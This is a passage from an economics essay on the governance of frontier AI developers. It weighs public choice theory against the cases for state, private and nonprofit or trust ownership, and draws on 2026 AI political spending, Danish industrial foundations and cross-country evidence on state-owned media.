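A politician who fills a steelworks with supporters gains their votes and perhaps their families', but one who controls what a broadcaster reports can influence its whole audience and keep viewers from learning about the hiring at the steelworks.

The model shows why the temptation is greater. In Shleifer and Vishny's notation, *L* is the number of unneeded workers and *w* is the wage of each. A politician in control stops adding workers where *B*′(*L*) = *wC*′(*T*), so the wage limits overstaffing. Suppose instead that *L* measures how far a broadcaster slants its news towards the government, and *w* is the cost of slanting it a little further. That cost is close to zero, because a false report costs about as much to make as a true one. The politician has no reason to stop until more bias would bring no more support, for example because viewers no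 longer believe the news. Control of information also makes every other abuse harder to correct, since voters can't punish what they never hear about. Djankov and co-authors later tested this prediction on the media of 97 countries.

An owner can bias an AI developer's models as easily as a broadcaster's coverage, and perhaps more easily. A broadcaster's owner has to persuade or replace many editors and reporters, while a small team can change a model's instructions for every user at once. But a developer's staff can leak such a change, as journalists can, and outsiders can ask a model the same question a thousand times and compare its answers with a rival model's.

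A state-owned chatbot would have less power to set the agenda than a state broadcaster. The broadcaster can lead the evening news with a minister's speech or leave out a scandal, while a chatbot mostly answers what people ask. Users who have heard of the scandal can keep pressing the chatbot about it, though those who haven't won't ask. This difference will shrink if people let AI systems choose their news.

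Old state broadcasters also often had a monopoly, because governments controlled the airwaves, but users of a state-owned chatbot could switch to another, including models they can download and run themselves. A government would have to block rivals, or require schools and public offices to use its own model, before it could expect to gain much from biasing that model, and public choice theory gives a reason to think it would try.

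Patronage through jobs mostly doesn't carry over to frontier developers, because they employ few people relative to their value. Politicians could choose where to build data centres, much as they once put factories in friendly districts. But voters now object to data centres, so a politician might reward supporters by building them elsewhere. A model can, however, do administrative work that a broadcaster cannot. A government that controlled the developer could use its model to search opponents' tax files for mistakes, without needing officials willing to do so.

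### The argument in 2026

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applied this reasoning in 2026 to proposals for government stakes in AI companies. It expects developers to compete for politicians' favour instead of for customers, and politicians to use their influence to shape what models may output. It cites the Trump administration, which used a special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. This case closely resembles Shleifer and Vishny's model, with shareholders paying to keep the jobs.

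Some of R Street's other evidence counts against its conclusion. It describes how Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened the licences of privately owned broadcasters because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. The episode shows that officials want to control information, but also that they can put pressure on a company without owning shares in it. Besley and Prat have modelled how a government can get private media to stay silent.

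In a second essay, R Street looks at three European companies in which governments held shares. Deutsche Telekom protected its old copper network while Germany fell behind Scandinavia in broadband, and R Street blames the government's stake. But the Swedish and Norwegian states also held large stakes in their main telephone companies, Telia and Telenor, so state ownership alone can't explain the difference. R Street admits that Airbus is a mixed case. French and German leaders haggled over whose workers would lose their jobs after the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule, yet the company became Boeing's equal.

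The best support for the argument comes from Renault. In 2015 the company's board proposed a resolution to keep one vote per share. The French government, which held 15% of the shares, wanted the double votes that a new law would give it. It spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily to almost 20%, and blocked the resolution. The government thus overruled the board on how much power the government itself would have. It could do this because its shares carried votes, which a passive fund would not have.

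Senator Sanders's bill would go much further. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that any AI company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts would have to double its number of shares and issue the new ones to the government, which would then own half the company. Seven commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the government's shares and choose representatives for each company's board. The representatives would have to pursue aims such as worker welfare and public safety even when these conflicted with the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

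The American Action Forum predicts that other directors would vote with the government's representatives for fear of retribution. It also objects that one commission would sit on the boards of companies that are supposed to compete. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies, but its representatives would all have the same instructions, and it would be hard to prove that similar votes came from an agreement. If half the shares gave the government effective control, the firm in the earlier example would spend about $506 million on unneeded jobs, compared with $400 million under full state ownership, because half the profits politicians could spend would belong to private investors.

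### Private regulators under public licence

Opponents of state ownership still have to explain who would restrain private developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, distrusts a single government regulator for public choice reasons. He thinks AI companies would influence it because they understand the technology better than its staff. He worries at least as much about lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose jobs AI might replace, who could lobby a central regulator to make the products less useful.

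Ball proposes that a government commission license several private regulators, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, or none. The regulator would audit the developer once a year, and in return nobody could sue the developer for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models, except in cases of recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. To stop developers from simply choosing the most lenient regulator, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer it had certified would immediately lose protection.

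That penalty might be too severe to use. If four of the five leading developers had chosen the same lax regulator, revoking its licence would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and the commission would face intense pressure not to do it. The regulator would then have much the same protection as Kornai's managers, who knew that the government was unwilling to close their firms. A private regulator with only five possible clients would also find it hard to fail one of them. Ball proposes limits on staff with industry ties, which would help with conflicts of interest but wouldn't make the regulator less dependent on a few clients. His plan does avoid giving politicians control of a developer, and a failed private regulator would be easier to replace than a failed ministry.

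### When owners capture the state

What public choice theory says about organised groups also applies to the owners of AI companies. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can give firms money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices, and firms offer campaign money and votes in return. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. According to R Street, the economist Alfred Kahn took charge of the board in the 1970s, decided that its capture by the airlines could not be fixed, and helped to abolish it.

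Political spending on AI is small compared with what is at stake. At Anthropic's November valuation of $2 trillion, a rule that changed the company's value by 0.1 per cent would be worth $2 billion. Leading the Future, the main network of political committees opposed to strict AI rules, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its biggest named donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to HR NEWS. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how the money was meant to block state AI laws and punish the politicians who promote them.

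Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules. Under Downs's theory, most voters have little reason to learn such details.

The results don't show that industry spending decided the election. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. But Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million supporting him, so the side that spent less won. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate who lost in a safe Republican state. This was its biggest bet of the general election, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super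 PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Its candidates won at least 41 of 48 races, but many were running in safe seats and had little record on AI. Supporting candidates who are certain to win doesn't change who sits in Congress, though it may give the donor better access to them.

Public attention limited what the money could do. In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes AI committees changing tactics as they met opposition from both parties. Stigler's theory works best on matters that voters ignore, such as the wording of a testing standard, and voters no longer ignore AI as a whole. Still, HR NEWS notes that voters didn't rank AI high among the issues that decided their vote.

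AI money was also on both sides. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and its donors include Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei. A follower of Stigler would suspect that Anthropic wants rules that smaller rivals can't afford. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, that is a fifth of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue and almost nothing for one with $50 billion. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener to Congress, but the AI law he wrote for California puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which makes it a poor barrier against small competitors.

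### The prize for capture

Defenders of private ownership reply that companies try to capture a state only when it controls something they want. A government that owns developers, hands out computing contracts or decides who may release a model gives every company more reason to buy influence. On this view, a larger state role worsens the problem Stigler described.

The 2026 elections support only part of this reply. Leading the Future was founded in August 2025, when state legislatures were already writing AI laws, so the threat of regulation seems to have attracted the money. But its donors were paying to keep the state's role small, and a company that defeats a safety rule gets what it wants from the government, just as one that wins a subsidy does. The possibility of government action is enough to attract political spending, even without a proposal for public ownership. The cryptocurrency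 industry's committee, Fairshake, spent $166 million, more than the two AI networks combined, although no government had proposed to own cryptocurrency firms.

Evidence on bribery also fits the reply only in part. In *State Ownership and Corruption*, Billon and Gillanders (2015) tested a simplified version of Shleifer and Vishny's model and found that firms with more state ownership tend to pay less in bribes. A one per cent increase in state ownership was associated with about $125 less in unofficial payments a year. The model predicts this, because a firm whose profits already belong to the Treasury has less private money for a politician to take. Lower bribes therefore don't prove that state-owned firms are free from capture, since a politician who can give a firm orders has less need to be paid by it.

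The reply is more convincing about officials' discretion than about the size of the state. An official who can choose which developer gets a licence or a rescue has a favour to sell, and each developer has a reason to outbid the others. Taxing every developer at the same rate could raise far more money and leave the official much less to sell, although companies would still lobby over the rate. R Street prefers broad taxes and general rules to government stakes, and its case for them doesn't assume that private owners are less self-interested than politicians.

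## The case for nonprofit and trust control

Politicians and private owners can both gain by misusing a frontier AI developer. Supporters of nonprofit control therefore want people who can't take its profits and don't need votes to appoint its directors. A nonprofit may earn a surplus of any size and pay salaries, but it may not distribute that surplus to the people who control it, a rule lawyers call the nondistribution constraint.

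### Contract failure

The law professor Henry Hansmann gave the best-known economic argument for barring nonprofits from distributing profits to those who control them in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). He started from what he called contract failure, in which buyers can't judge what they are getting and so can't bargain for quality. For example, families choosing a nursing home rarely see how staff treat a relative at night.

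Suppose a nursing home could save $100,000 a year by cutting its night staff, and no family would notice. An owner could keep all of the saving, while a nonprofit's manager might only turn some of it into a nicer office or an easier job, worth perhaps $20,000 to her. In general, a person who can enjoy a fraction *φ* of a saving *S* will cheat if *φS* exceeds *k*, the value that person puts on a clear conscience and on not getting caught. If *k* is $50,000 for both, the owner cheats and the manager doesn't. Families who understand this will prefer the nonprofit even if they never learn anything about its care.

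*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) objects that the nonprofit manager's $20,000 worth of comfort should be compared with the nothing she gets if she doesn't cheat, rather than with $100,000, so she will cheat too. Since buyers can't tell good care from bad, the price falls until only the worst care is worth providing. Untrustworthy providers can also register as nonprofits at no greater cost than trustworthy ones, so buyers learn little from nonprofit status. The argument that the manager will cheat assumes that managers care only about income and leisure, which makes *k* zero. With any larger *k*, some savings would tempt an owner but not a nonprofit's manager.

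Hansmann limited the theory in a reply to a critic, writing that contract failure is much weaker for services that nonprofits typically sell than for those that donors typically pay for. This limit is relevant to AI developers because they mostly sell services.

### When the people at risk are not the buyers

A company that buys an AI model to write software can test the software, but it can't easily tell whether the developer protects the company's data or whether the model behaves worse outside tests. Hansmann's theory applies to those problems. It doesn't apply to a hospital patient who suffers when somebody else uses the model for a cyberattack, because the patient has no contract with the developer and can't reward a trustworthy one by buying from it.

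Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, criticised Hansmann for treating donors and customers alike. A donor to famine relief pays for food that somebody else will eat and can't check that it arrived. AI safety is more like famine relief than nursing home care because it protects people other than the customer, but no donor is paying on their behalf. Customers may even prefer a less careful developer if its models are cheaper or arrive sooner.

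The constraint can still protect outsiders by changing what the people in charge stand to gain. In the earlier example, a developer gained $80 million on average by releasing a model three months early, after allowing for its small share of the possible damage. An executive with 2% of the shares would gain $1.6 million, while a trustee who owns no shares would have no financial reason to approve the release. But the trustee has to know about the missing tests and have the power to delay the release. Trustees may also want the prestige of overseeing the leading developer, which they could lose by delaying.

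Staff may resemble Hansmann's donors more than customers do. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) cites research suggesting that people work harder, and for less pay, when they trust that their effort serves a cause and won't become profit for shareholders. This applies less well to OpenAI and Anthropic, where a nonprofit or trust restricts who holds control rights, but outside investors share the profits and many employees own stock.

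### Who can enforce a purpose

A promise to serve humanity matters legally only if somebody can enforce it, and for an American charity that is mainly the state attorney general. A charity's directors owe it duties of care and loyalty, as a company's directors do, and also a duty of obedience to its mission. The attorney general can demand records, ask a court to remove directors or recover misspent money, and oppose a sale of the charity's assets. Hwang and Lund point out that attorney general offices generally lack the resources and incentives to monitor nonprofits closely. An attorney general is much more likely to notice a restructuring worth billions than a shortened safety test.

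Attorneys general also have political interests. In 2002, the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey and funds a school for poor children planned to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to halt the sale. Klick and Sitkoff, whom Hwang and Lund cite, argue that the intervention reduced the company's value and social welfare. Even if they are wrong, the case shows that giving control to a charity doesn't prevent elected officials from intervening in a company's decisions.

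A public benefit corporation has no public supervisor of this kind. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, only shareholders can sue over how the directors weigh profit against the stated purpose. They must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Listing a very valuable company would therefore allow many more investors to sue. A hospital patient might sue for an injury under ordinary liability law, but not on the grounds that the directors gave public safety too little weight.

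Even a shareholder who qualifies to sue will struggle to win. Delaware law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. The law gives directors considerable freedom to put the company's purpose ahead of profit, but seldom forces them to. The board can also remove the purpose from the company's charter with a majority of shareholder votes.

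A purpose trust puts the purpose one level above the company, in the trust that votes its shares. Ordinary trusts need beneficiaries because someone has to be able to take the trustees to court. Delaware and some other states allow a trust to have a purpose instead of beneficiaries if someone is appointed to enforce it. That person can ask a court to make the trustees follow the trust's terms, but the trust has no more power over the company than its shares provide. For example, in 2022 the family of Yvon Chouinard, founder of the clothing company Patagonia, gave all the company's voting shares, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust. The other 98%, which carry no votes, went to an environmental nonprofit.

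A company can also create special shares that elect some or all of its directors and have little or no claim on profits, as Anthropic has done for its trust. The holder can choose directors and usually dismiss them, but can't give them orders, because they owe their duties to the company. The charter sets out when these shares lapse and who may change their terms, so a trust that can appoint a majority of directors could still lose that power.

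### Companies that foundations own

Contract failure can't be the only reason for nonprofit ownership. A foundation controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, even though customers can judge beer for themselves. Denmark has more than 1,300 industrial foundations, nonprofits whose main task is usually to own and preserve a company, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. About 400 of them are economically significant. Founders often set one up when they have no suitable heir.

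*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 companies controlled by industrial foundations with about 50,000 other Danish firms from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving past the age of 40, against 10% for the others. These figures exaggerate the difference, because founders typically donate their companies only after about 30 years, so firms that failed earlier could not join the foundation-owned group. The paper therefore also compared firms that had already reached 30, and found that 30% of the foundation-owned ones had gone by the age of 60, compared with 80% of the rest. American hospitals show a similar pattern. Hwang and Lund cite a study in which about 0.9% of for-profit hospitals closed each year, compared with about 0.2% of nonprofit ones.

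The Danish companies also borrowed less. Shareholders' equity made up about 11 percentage points more of their assets than at comparable firms, where it averaged around 42%. But family firms share many of these traits. The equity gap with family firms was smaller, at 6 points, and foundation-owned companies were not clearly less likely than family firms to close or merge.

The evidence that foundations take a longer view is weaker. Thomsen and colleagues used an index of long-term behaviour that runs from 0 to 1 and covers finance, investment and employment. Foundation-owned firms averaged 0.48 and others 0.46, a difference that came mostly from cautious finance. Large foundation-owned firms scored slightly below other large firms on investment, but that part of the index is unreliable because many firms don't report their research spending.

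The study also cannot show that foundations caused any of this. Founders who already think long term may be more likely to choose a foundation. Thomsen and colleagues added in a *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund the research. These funders had an interest in the answer, though that is no reason to reject the figures.

Thomsen and colleagues did not test financial returns. In other work, Thomsen and Hansmann found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as listed companies with ordinary investors, but took less risk and grew more slowly. This suggests that companies without profit-seeking owners need not become severely inefficient.

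A company's survival and profit are weak evidence of its safety, since it can last a century while harming people outside it. The closest evidence on how foundation ownership affects outsiders comes from IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, which summarises a study of firms in 28 countries. Foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. Such ratings depend heavily on companies' own disclosures and weren't designed to measure the risk of a rare disaster.

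### Novo Nordisk and the need for capital

Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is probably the Danish company most like a frontier AI developer. It depends on expensive research, its products can hurt people, and its foundation has about three-quarters of the votes with little more than a quarter of the shares. The foundation also uses its power. In October 2025, after the board and the foundation failed to agree on changes to the board, the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. The dispute followed a collapse in the share price and was about how to run the business better, so it doesn't show whether the foundation would give up profit for safety.

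The biggest difference is that Novo Nordisk can fund its research from drug sales, while a frontier developer has to keep raising money from outsiders. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can finance much of their expansion from their own cash flow. Another difference is that regulators have to approve each Novo Nordisk drug before it goes on sale.

Suppose a foundation starts with 55% of a developer's shares, and in each funding round the developer sells new shares equal to 15% of the enlarged company. If every share carries one vote, the foundation loses its majority in the first round. If the foundation's shares instead carry ten votes each, it still has 76% of the votes after five rounds, when it owns only 24% of the company. It loses its majority only in the twelfth round.

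Extra votes can therefore preserve the foundation's legal control for a long time, but they don't oblige anybody to invest. Before each funding round, investors can demand that the foundation give up some of its powers, and if the foundation refuses, the developer may be unable to afford next year's computing. Novo Nordisk's foundation can turn such investors away. An AI developer's foundation could do the same only by accepting slower growth, as Danish foundations seem to, and the developer might soon fall behind the frontier. Falling behind would defeat the developer's purpose if that purpose were to influence how the most powerful systems are built, though it would be acceptable if the purpose were only to avoid causing harm itself.

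### A board that answers to nobody

The main objection to nonprofit control is that it makes the board independent by removing the people who could hold the board to account. Shareholders can vote out a company's directors and voters can remove a government, but a foundation's directors often choose their own successors. *Agents Without Principals* warns that a nonprofit without shareholders can become inefficient, or spend money on activities that its customers wouldn't choose to pay for. An AI developer's board could also misjudge a danger, and outsiders might be unable to correct it.

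Hwang and Lund reply that a purpose can serve many of the same functions as shareholders. It helps managers decide between competing aims, motivates staff, and gives employees and others a standard by which to challenge the board. They cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, in which firms with a clear purpose performed better financially. But employees may find a purpose more convincing when their firm is doing well. The study also measured stock returns, so it included firms with both shareholders and a purpose.

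The Danish data offer better support. Top managers generally left foundation-owned companies less often than other firms, but their departures rose more after a year of losses, by about 0.11 per company compared with 0.03 elsewhere. This difference was not clear among large firms. Foundation boards evidently can dismiss managers without pressure from shareholders. But Denmark has little corruption and a public authority that supervises industrial foundations, and American attorneys general may not watch charities as closely.

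A loss is also much easier to recognise than a betrayal of purpose. Hwang and Lund say a purpose should be specific, and "the long-term benefit of humanity" is not. A board could cite it to delay a dangerous model, or to release the same model quickly so that a less careful rival doesn't get ahead. Employees who object to either decision would struggle to prove that the board had broken its promise.

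A trust's founders could make the promise more specific by requiring independent testing before every release, publishing the results, and letting a named outsider go to court if the board skipped a test. This would make the board more accountable, but it would also give that outsider, and whoever appoints them, some control over the developer.

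## What the media evidence shows about state ownership

Governments have owned newspapers and broadcasters for generations, so the media offer the best evidence of what a state does with a firm that supplies information. The economic case for state ownership of the media also looks strong, because news is a public good and producing it has large economies of scale. The BBC's early managers used such arguments to defend their monopoly of British broadcasting. Yet in 1974 Ronald Coase pointed out an inconsistency among economists who favoured public ownership of other industries, which was that they generally wanted a private press.

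*Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh, Nenova and Shleifer, 2003) used ownership data from 97 countries to test the public interest theory against public choice theory. Under the public interest theory, governments own media to inform their citizens, so more accountable governments should own more media, and the press should be freer where the state owns more of it. Public choice theory predicts the opposite of both.

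### Who owned the media in 1999

For each country, Djankov and colleagues recorded who owned the five daily newspapers with the highest circulation, the five television stations with the most viewers, and the top radio station. They left out newspapers and television stations that carried no local news. On average, the five newspapers had two-thirds of national circulation and the five television stations had about 90% of viewing.

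The researchers identified each owner by votes and ignored claims on profits. They started with a newspaper's largest holder of votes, then found the largest holder of votes in that holder, and so on up the chain, requiring at least 20% of the votes at every link. For example, the Saguier family had 72% of the votes in Argentina's *La Nación*, so the paper counted as family-owned.

Some outlets were hard to classify, and Djankov and colleagues chose rules that would, if anything, understate the influence of the state. They counted the BBC as state-owned because in practice the prime minister chose its governors, and they did the same for a station that Myanmar's army ran directly. They did not count a newspaper belonging to Kenya's ruling party as state-owned, since the party would keep it after losing power. They classified Singapore's five leading dailies as family-owned, although the government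 had to approve the owners of shares that carried 200 votes each.

On average, families controlled 57% of newspapers and states controlled 29%, while states controlled 60% of television stations and families controlled 34%. States also owned 72% of the top radio stations. Only 4% of media firms had widely dispersed shareholders. Djankov and colleagues infer that influence over public opinion is so valuable that somebody will take control of a media firm whenever control is available. Control of most frontier AI developers is similarly concentrated in a founder or a small group.

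State-owned newspapers had 61% of the leading papers' circulation in Africa and half of it in the Middle East and North Africa. No state owned a leading newspaper in Western Europe or the Americas. But state-owned stations had 55% of the leading stations' audience in Western Europe, and a much smaller share in the Americas.

### What went with state ownership

Autocratic governments owned much more of the media than less autocratic ones did. Djankov and colleagues compared countries with similar incomes, school enrolment and state ownership in the rest of the economy. The state's share of newspaper circulation was 67 percentage points higher in the most autocratic country than in the least autocratic, and its share of television viewing was 58 points higher. This is hard to reconcile with the public interest theory, because the governments with the least reason to serve the public owned the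 most.

They then estimated how various outcomes differed with state ownership, using the equation

*Y* = *a* + *bS* + controls + error,

where *Y* is an outcome such as political rights and *S* is the share of circulation or viewing held by state outlets, from 0 to 1. The controls are income per person, state ownership elsewhere in the economy, primary school enrolment and autocracy. The coefficient *b* is the expected difference between a country whose leading outlets all belong to the state and an otherwise similar country where none do. An asterisk marks a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.

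| Outcome | Newspapers | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Political rights (scale of 0 to 1) | −0.18* | −0.12 |
| Civil liberties (0 to 1) | −0.15* | −0.07 |
| Security of property (0 to 1) | −0.27* | −0.02 |
| Journalists in jail, 1997–99 (0 to 1) | +0.45* | +0.41* |
| Chance that the state has no monopoly of internet access (percentage points) | −42* | −13 |
| Life expectancy (years) | −9.8* | −9.6* |
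| People with adequate sanitation (percentage points) | −28* | −15 |

The 0.18 difference in political rights is about one step on the seven-point scale behind the index. Djankov and colleagues found no outcome that was reliably better where the state owned more of the media.

The results on jailing journalists depend on the data source. With another organisation's count, which covered only 1999, the links between state ownership and both jailings and closures of newspapers and stations were too weak to distinguish from chance. The paper also warns that a government in full control may have nobody left to jail. Seven of the 52 democracies in the sample jailed journalists, compared with 11 of 28 near-democracies and 6 of 17 autocracies.

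For political and economic freedom, the results are much stronger for newspapers than for television. Djankov and colleagues suggest that private newspapers, which are more common than private television, keep a check on state broadcasters. Outcomes were indeed worse where the state owned both. They also tested whether monopoly was the real problem by sorting countries into four groups by the state's share of the press. They found no strong pattern, though countries in the lowest group did slightly better than those in the middle, which is weak evidence that partial state ownership also does harm.

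### Whether ownership is the cause

State ownership of newspapers is associated with a loss of almost ten years of life, which is hard to believe as an effect of ownership. In the same regression, offsetting that loss would take about $21,000 of extra income per person. State ownership of television is associated with nearly as large a loss, but it has no clear link with civil liberties or secure property. If state media shortened lives by hiding the government's failures, one would expect political freedom to suffer too. Something else about these countries probably explains much of the health result.

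The same doubt applies to the political results, because repressive governments may choose to own media. If governments that want to silence critics both buy newspapers and jail journalists, state ownership would be correlated with jailing even if it caused no arrests, and selling the newspapers would not reduce the number of journalists in jail.

Djankov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, because they compare countries at one point in time and have no case where ownership changed for unrelated reasons. Their main answer is that they already control for autocracy, poverty and general state ownership, so any missing factor must be closely tied to a government's wish to control information. This narrows the possible explanations but leaves the most worrying one, which is that a wish to control information could cause both state ownership and repression.

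If the governments that most want to control information are the ones that buy newspapers, they are presumably not buying them to correct a market failure. That would support public choice theory's claim about why governments own media, but it would be weaker evidence of what would happen if a government without that motive acquired a newspaper or an AI developer.

The newspaper results are also weak evidence about rich democracies, because none of those in the sample had a state-owned newspaper among its top five. Television is the better comparison, since state broadcasters had 80% of the leading stations' audience in Denmark and 60% in Britain, both of which had a free press. To check whether rich countries were driving their results, Djankov and colleagues left out OECD members, and almost all the links with newspaper ownership remained. This addresses the concern that state ownership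 is merely a proxy for poverty, but it removes most established democracies from the comparison.

They also report that their results hold within Europe, within the Americas, and within Africa and the Middle East, though with less statistical certainty. In the Americas, this can apply only to television, because all the leading newspapers there were private.

Comparing Ukrainian channels during an election avoids the problem of differences between countries. Observers from the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe found that the main state channel gave 51% of its election coverage to the incumbent president, and that three-quarters of this was favourable, although the law required state media to be balanced. STB, a private channel, gave him 23%, of which 40% was favourable. But Inter, also private, gave him 48.5%, of which 73% was favourable, and one of its three shareholders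 was a deputy speaker of parliament. State ownership was therefore one way to get favourable coverage, and influence over a private owner worked about as well.

### Italy after the 2001 election

A change of government within one country is a better test, because control of the broadcaster changes while most other things stay the same. Durante and Knight (2012), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, studied Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right coalition won the 2001 election. The speakers of the two houses of parliament appointed the board of Rai, the public broadcaster, and both now came from that coalition. Berlusconi owned Italy's main private channels both before and after the election, so a change in Rai's news relative to theirs is more likely to reflect the change of government.

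Durante and Knight compared the content of news programmes before and after the change, and used surveys of which news programme people preferred. They found that news on public television moved to the right. Some viewers responded by changing programmes, and left-leaning viewers could turn to Rai 3, a public channel with long-standing ties to the left. This switching significantly but not completely offset the shift.

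An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 60% of viewers watch a neutral programme and 40% watch one that slants 20 points to the left, so the average viewer sees news 8 points to the left. A new government then moves the neutral programme 20 points to the right. If nobody switches, the average becomes 4 points to the right, a shift of 12 points. If a tenth of all viewers switch from the first programme to the second, the average becomes neutral, a shift of 8 points. Switching has undone a third of the change in the average, but viewers who stayed with the first programme still see news 20 points further to the right than before.

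The Italian case is good evidence that a change of government can alter a public broadcaster's news even where elections are free and private channels exist. It may not be typical of democracies, since few prime ministers own the main private competitor. Unusually, Italian viewers could also switch between public channels with different political leanings, which would not have been possible if Rai had only one newsroom.

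Later research suggests that Italian viewers did not fully correct for bias, although they had had years to notice the slant in Berlusconi's favour. Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015) found that after digital television gave people many more channels, at least 20% of those who used it changed how they voted. Because Berlusconi's private channels contributed to the slant, this result does not isolate the effect of state ownership.

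News can also be biased by what it leaves out, which viewers notice less easily than a flattering report. *Panem et circenses* analyses more than 20,000 hours of Italian television news around the financial crisis of 2011, when Berlusconi was again prime minister, and describes the removal of political news as a way to win support.

### Public media in 33 countries

Neff and Pickard (2021), in *Funding Democracy*, view public media much more favourably. They compared data on public broadcasters in 33 countries, mostly from 2018 and 2019, with the countries' scores on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. Countries that spent more on public media per person tended to score higher. The rank correlation was 0.75 for total funding and 0.68 for public money alone, where 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

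Richer countries can afford both better broadcasters and better institutions, however. Income per person had a correlation of 0.73 with the democracy index and 0.69 with public funding. The standard formula for removing the influence of a third factor gives

(0.683 − 0.732 × 0.692) / √((1 − 0.732²)(1 − 0.692²)) ≈ 0.36

for public funding and democracy. By Neff and Pickard's own scale, this is a weak link. They do not claim that funding causes democracy, and think it plausible that wealth, public media and democracy strengthen one another.

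The choice of countries also explains part of the contrast with Djankov and colleagues. Neff and Pickard included only countries that the index ranked as full or flawed democracies, because they wanted to leave out broadcasters that mainly speak for the government. Their results can therefore show which kinds of public media go with stronger democracy among countries that are already democratic, but not whether setting up a state broadcaster is safe.

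Even so, the study is strong evidence against the view that state funding of news must lead to despotism. Norway spent about $111 of public money per person on its broadcaster and ranked first for democracy. Neff and Pickard also cite research finding that public media were no less critical of governments than unsubsidized private media. The predictions of public choice theory evidently fail in some countries, most likely because ministers there have few ways to reward or punish the broadcaster.

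### Safeguards and their limits

Neff and Pickard checked each broadcaster for five legal safeguards. Each limits a different power that ministers might otherwise use.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder for ministers | Countries with it, of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| A law or charter makes the broadcaster an independent institution | Running it as a government department | 31 |
| The board is separate from the managers | Directing daily work through the board | 25 |
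| No member of the government appoints directors or top executives alone | Filling the top posts with allies | 24 |
| Households pay a licence fee or similar charge | Moving the money to other parts of the budget | 19 |
| Funding is set for several years | Punishing coverage in the next budget | 7 |

When Neff and Pickard put all five variables into one statistical model of the democracy index, only multiyear funding had a clear link to it. The model did not control for income, and the seven countries with multiyear funding (Norway, Iceland, Sweden, Denmark, Germany, Britain and Australia) are all rich. Finland and New Zealand ranked among the top five without it. Secure funding still plausibly matters, because an annual budget gives ministers a regular chance to retaliate. *Public Media Autonomy and Accountability*, a study of 12 leading democracies by Benson, Powers and Neff, also recommends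 secure funding, along with charters that restrict partisan influence.

Neff and Pickard acknowledge that formal rules don't guarantee independence. Their data give Italy four of the five safeguards, all except multiyear funding. Italy's rules have changed since 2001, but its experience shows that appointments can go through parliament and still give the election winner control of the board. Appointments protect a broadcaster better if the opposition has to agree to them, or if directors' terms outlast a parliament.

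State Media Monitor, a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center, classifies outlets by how independent they are in practice, based on their funding, ownership and governance, and editorial control (*2025 State Media Study*, 2025). The project's *A Typology* (2022) sets out seven models, from full state control to full independence. An outlet can depend on the state for its money, its management or both and still count as independent if its editors decide what to publish. Djankov and colleagues could not make this distinction with their data, and they put the BBC in the same category as the Myanmar army's station.

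Most state and public media are not independent. State Media Monitor's *Global Study* (2026) covers 588 outlets in 168 jurisdictions and finds that governments, ruling parties or state-linked interests control or have captured 493 of them (83.8%). The other 95 are independent. The share was about 85% of 606 outlets a year earlier (State Media Monitor, 2025), but the list of outlets changed between editions, so the small fall may not reflect any real change in independence.

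The worldwide figure counts each outlet once, whatever the size of its audience, and includes many outlets in undemocratic countries. State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in Sub-Saharan Africa in 2026* (2026) lists 145 outlets, of which only two are independent, both in Côte d'Ivoire. The world average is therefore a poor guide to whether a new public body in Norway would be independent, and it greatly overstates the chance of independence in most of Africa. It still shows that independence is rare and that a government that simply sets up a state outlet should not expect it to be independent.

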